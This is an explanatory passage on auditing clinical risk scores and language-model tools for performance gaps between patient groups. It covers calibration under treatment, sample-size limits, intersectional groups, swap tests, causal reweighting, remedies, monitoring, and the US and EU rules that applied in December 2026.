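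A score that works well can look miscalibrated after a hospital adopts it, because doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the illness it predicted. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) explains how this can distort a comparison between groups.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients with a score of 20%, and without treatment 20% of each group would fall ill. Treatment halves the risk, but patients in A get it more often.

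| | Group A: patients | Group A: fall ill | Group B: patients | Group B: fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 80 | 300 | 30 |
| Untreated | 200 | 40 | 700 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 1,000 | 170 (17%) |

The score was exactly right in both groups, but it now seems to overstate risk by 8 percentage points in A and 3 in B. If the hospital recalibrated it on these data, patients in A would score 12% and patients in B 17%. With a treatment threshold of 15%, doctors would then stop treating the patients in A, whose risk would return to 20%.

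Treatment also distorts the error rates. It prevented 80 cases in group A, and each of those patients counts as a false positive even though the flag helped them.

Neher and Wolfson therefore compare the score with the outcome patients would have had without treatment. Nobody observes this outcome in treated patients, so they estimate it with two models:

1. The first model uses the untreated patients to predict the outcome from characteristics such as age and blood pressure.
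2. The second estimates each patient's chance of getting the treatment. Untreated patients who resemble the treated ones then receive more weight, so that they can stand in for them.
3. A formula combines the two models. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either model is correct, which is why statisticians call it "doubly robust".

In the example, the untreated patients would give the right answer without any models, since 20% of them fell ill in each group. In a real hospital, doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker, and may not record why. The untreated patients are then healthier than the treated ones were before treatment, so the method understates the untreated risk. It also fails if doctors treat every flagged patient, because there are no untreated flagged patients left for comparison. Neher and Wolfson say the method is most convincing in randomised trials, and they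 tried it on one that randomly assigned clot-dissolving drugs to heart attack patients.

An auditor who lacks such data can at least report how many patients in each group got the treatment. The auditor could also use records from before the hospital adopted the score, though doctors may already have been treating high-risk patients then.

### How many cases an error rate needs

Suppose 40 patients in a group fall ill and the score misses 8 of them. The false negative rate is 20%, but its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 35%. If the score misses 40 of 400 cases in a larger group, the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 25, so the audit can't distinguish no disparity from a very serious one.

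The precision of an FNR estimate depends on the number of cases, not the number of patients. In a group with a base rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 250 cases, or 5,000 patients, to estimate an FNR of 20% to within 5 percentage points. The FPR estimate is usually much more precise because most patients stay well.

Roy and colleagues propose that every audit print the smallest gap it could reliably find. With n cases in the smallest group and a typical rate of p, they calculate

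**minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √[2p(1 − p) / n].**

If the false negative rate (FNR) is 20% and each group has 40 patients who had the outcome, the smallest real gap in FNR that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is 25 percentage points. If one of the groups is very large, that minimum falls to about 18 points, which is still nearly as large as the FNR.

In the paper's simulation, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and 12,000 gave 88%. The paper's text gives 8,000 as the number needed for an 80% chance, which does not match its table. All 78 groups in the paper's benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients, and the median group had 308.

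Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The minimum detectable gap was 33 points, so an auditor who concluded from these results that the score treats all ages alike could be missing a real difference.

The opposite mistake is to trust the largest gaps. When Roy and colleagues divided patients by both race and insurance into 14 groups, the largest difference between any two groups averaged 70 points. But the smallest group had about three cases, and with so many tiny groups, chance alone will make some pair look very different. Roy and colleagues had not planned a significance test for these combinations and do not present the gaps as findings.

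The minimum detectable gap is only a rough guide. Differences by neighbourhood deprivation averaged 54 points, below the calculated minimum of 67, yet they were significant for all 16 diseases. The formula uses only the smallest group, while the test uses all of them. An interval around each signed gap is more informative than the minimum or a p-value.

### Combined groups

A score can pass a check by race and another by sex but still fail one for Black women or Asian men. The Boston emergency study tested how much this matters by correcting its models once for race or ethnicity and gender separately, and once for their combinations. To correct calibration, the researchers kept adjusting the predictions until the average prediction and the admission rate differed by at most one percentage point in every band of scores in every group. They also ran the calibration test on 22,222 visits to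 a children's hospital.

| Average across combined groups | No correction | Separate characteristics | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| FNR, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Correcting for the combinations roughly doubled the improvement among adults but added less among children. The models' area under the curve (AUC) changed by no more than 0.01.

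These averages give a tiny group as much weight as a large one, even though the results for tiny groups are very uncertain. Among non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital, the FNR fell from 13.4% to 10.3% when the model took account of combinations. But the interval around the 10.3% is 0 to 29%, and the hospital had only 28 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native children of either sex.

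The study reports this change as significant (p = 0.02), but it calculated the p-value from 100 random splits of the same visits. More splits would have lowered the p-value without adding any patients, so it is not evidence that the improvement would recur at another hospital.

An auditor should specify in advance which combinations of groups matter, set a minimum number of cases for each, and report any that fall below it as untested. Pooling data from several years or hospitals may bring some of these combinations above the minimum.

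Errors may also affect groups that the auditor did not think to check. Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" searches for these groups by repeatedly splitting patients on the characteristic where predictions and outcomes diverge most. It stops when the divergence is no larger than expected by chance. In simulations with 1,000 patients, it wrongly reported a difference in about 5% of runs where none existed and detected large miscalibration in 94%. It identified the characteristics behind a small miscalibration only 6% of the time.

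They applied it to 30,510 patients from the heart attack trial and six models that predict death within 30 days, all with AUCs between about 0.78 and 0.82. One of the most detailed models still substantially understated risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had waited a long time for relief. An audit by age and sex would not have isolated this group. Because the method searches for the largest errors, it tends to exaggerate them, so an auditor should use new data to remeasure the error in any group it finds.

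### Swap tests for tools that read text

If a numerical score includes sex as a variable, swapping a patient's sex only reveals part of its formula. A swap test is more useful for a language model, whose response to gender can't be read from a formula.

The test has four parts:

1. Submit each original description twice, with identical wording and settings, to measure how often the model disagrees with itself.
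2. Change one detail and submit the description again through the same service. If names accompany gender, test them separately as well as together.
3. Subtract the flips against one group from those against the other to cancel most of the noise, and report the difference per 100 pairs with an interval.
4. Measure calibration and error rates on the original descriptions only, by comparing real women with real men.

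Smaller imbalances take more pairs to detect. With a flip rate of 12%, about 500 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an imbalance as large as DeepSeek's (4.4 per 100 pairs). Detecting an imbalance of one per 100 would take about 9,400 pairs. A hospital that tries 50 descriptions and sees no pattern can't rule out an imbalance of either size.

A swap test also misses any hints of sex or race that appear in both versions, such as a medication or an address. Comparing error rates between groups of real patients can reveal the resulting gap, but not which hint caused it.

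### Finding the cause of a gap

A difference in performance between groups does not show that the model could do better for either group. Pfohl and colleagues examined several ways in which groups can differ and found that the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them, even with large, representative datasets. They recommend checking whether a specific difference between the groups accounts for the gap.

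In a hypothetical example, a score assigns a 10% risk to lower-risk patients and a 40% risk to higher-risk patients, and is correct in both groups. The clinic flags patients who score 25% or more.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk patients | 800, of whom 80 fall ill | 400, of whom 40 fall ill | 1,200, of whom 120 fall ill |
| Higher-risk patients | 200, of whom 80 fall ill | 600, of whom 240 fall ill | 800, of whom 320 fall ill |
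| FNR | 50% | 14% | 27% |

To check whether the mix of patients explains A's high FNR, the auditor takes everyone in the last column and reweights them to match A, with 80% lower-risk and 20% higher-risk patients. The weighted FNR is

(0.8 × 10%) / (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%) = 50%.

This equals A's actual FNR, so the mix explains the whole gap.

If the score understates risk for A's lower-risk patients, so that 20% of them fall ill rather than 10%, A's FNR becomes 66.7% and the reweighted figure is 62.5%. The remaining 4-point gap comes from something other than the mix, but it understates the problem because A's own patients make up two thirds of the lower-risk patients in the comparison. Reweighting only B's patients to match A would give 50%, a difference of nearly 17 points.

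The right variable to control for depends on how the groups differ.

| How the groups differ | What to match | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of patients differs, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk | Patients' characteristics | The model does not use the group, or uses it and predicts as well as possible |
| The base rate differs, but the disease looks the same in both groups | The outcome | The model does not use the group |
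| Patients with the same characteristics have different risks | The score | The model uses the group and predicts as well as possible in each |

In the second case, the FPR and FNR already match across groups, and only measures such as PPV differ. The blood test described earlier is an example if its score doesn't use group membership.

An auditor rarely knows which row applies, but the test can help them find out. Pfohl and colleagues used it to compare racial and ethnic groups in US census data. Differences in people's characteristics explained more of the performance gaps for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model also improved its predictions for nearly every group.

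A serious limitation of matching is that a poor model can pass it. A model that ignores a useful test result may perform equally badly for similar patients in both groups, in which case the reweighted gap will be zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also assume that outcome records are accurate. Even if the mix of patients explains a gap, it may be worth narrowing with a better test.

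KAISEN automatically diagnoses the causes of disparities, and the most useful part of Roy and colleagues' work is their attempts to make this diagnosis fail. They created one kind of disparity in which proxy variables for a disadvantaged group misled the model, and another in which many recorded outcomes for uninsured patients were wrong. The method changed the proxy variables to see how far the predictions moved, and measured how far predictions and recorded outcomes disagreed in each group.

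| Test | Runs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One cause or none, correct variables tested | 144 | Correct in all 144 |
| Both causes present | 48 | "Model" in 21, "outcome records" in 27 |
| Model at fault, but unrelated variables tested | 48 | "No material disparity" in 36, "outcome records" in 12 |

In the last test, the method never found the real cause, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. An auditor who reports that a model does not rely on stand-ins for race should therefore list the variables tested and give reasons for choosing them. The perfect score in the first test means little for hospitals, because the method compared each set of patients that had a disparity with an otherwise matching set that had none, and no hospital has such a matching set.

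### Choosing a remedy and watching it

The remedy should match the cause. Auditors should recommend predicting a different outcome for label bias, recalibrating or using better variables for miscalibration, using better predictors for an error-rate gap in a calibrated score, and removing the demographic detail for a swap asymmetry.

Roy and colleagues' tests suggest that a remedy for one problem often does little for another. They tried two remedies for disparities by insurance in 48 runs. Recalibrating the score in each group reduced calibration error in 33 of the 48 runs, but it narrowed the error-rate gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. Choosing a separate threshold for each group then narrowed the gap in all 48, from an average of 51 points to 22.

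This is a strong result for separate thresholds only if a narrower gap is the goal. Roy and colleagues measured the larger of the group differences in FNR and FPR, but not its direction, so the gap could have narrowed because the score missed fewer cases in the worse-off group or because it missed more in the other. The Boston emergency study avoided this ambiguity by training its models to reduce the highest FNR of any group while keeping overall accuracy high. Missing more cases in a better-served group would not have helped meet that goal.

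After any change, the auditor should therefore repeat steps 3 to 5 and check that net benefit has not fallen in any group. The new results must come from patients whose data were not used to choose the remedy.

A tool that passes the audit can still fail later, as patients, treatments or record-keeping change. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that checks the error-rate gap in successive batches of 1,200 patients. It adds up how far the gap exceeds its usual level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. At the middle of three limits, it detected 40 of 48 harmful changes after an average delay of about 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms.

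All 27 false alarms came from one of three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A limit that suits one hospital may therefore fail at another. Because the patients were simulated, these figures do not predict how a real monitor would perform, but they are a good reason for each hospital to set the limit using its own data.

### What the rules require in December 2026

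US and European rules cover parts of this audit, but none of the four discussed here requires all of it.

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both simple formulas and AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

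Almost every clinical score uses age or sex, so the duty is broad, but the regulation doesn't specify a test. A hospital that checked whether the care-management score used race as an input would have found that it didn't, because the score's bias came from predicting cost. The general ban would still apply to such a score, but someone would first have to discover the bias.

A second set of US rules concerns information from developers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include the tool's intended use, its training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have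 to manage the risks of these tools. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to ask for the attributes and said this information could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rules.

ONC is now removing both requirements through a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, published on October 28, 2026. They remain in force until December 28, when most of the rule takes effect, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC says it aims to reduce burdens on developers and promote innovation (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

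Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's more specific reasons, including that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. It replies that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy and monitor software, a point some public comments also made. That objection is persuasive for an audit, because the person checking for label bias needs to know what outcome the developer chose, even though a doctor treating patients does not. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside Food and Drug Administration device review, which leaves Section 1557 as the only federal safeguard for them.

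The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage systems and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must also state how well it performs for specific groups.

The 2024 text of the Act applied these duties to triage systems from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Under either schedule, the duties do not yet bind the maker of a risk score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Whether they bind the maker of a triage system depends on whether the dates were postponed, so a hospital buying such a system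 should check the current consolidated text.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for researchers who publish prediction models, is the closest match to the audit described here, though it is not a law. It calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals in key subgroups. Researchers should also explain why they chose the outcome and whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups. But a clearly reported outcome may still not reflect need. For example, the Boston emergency study followed a TRIPOD guideline but did not test whether admission meant the same thing for Black and white patients.

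| | Error-rate gap | Label bias | Swap asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | Only if the hospital chooses to measure it | Prohibited if discriminatory, but easy to miss | Only if the hospital chooses to test for it |
| ONC source attributes, until December 28 | If the developer reports error rates by group | May reveal a poor choice of outcome | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | If the developer reports error rates by group | Possibly, through the examination of data | Not specifically |
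| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, if authors report error rates by group | Raises the question without requiring a test | No |

Hospitals can fill some of these gaps through their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample clauses, a pre-purchase checklist, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race as a variable. A useful contract would give the hospital the outcome definition, the results and number of cases for each group, and permission to run its own swap tests. It would also require new results whenever the developer updates the model.
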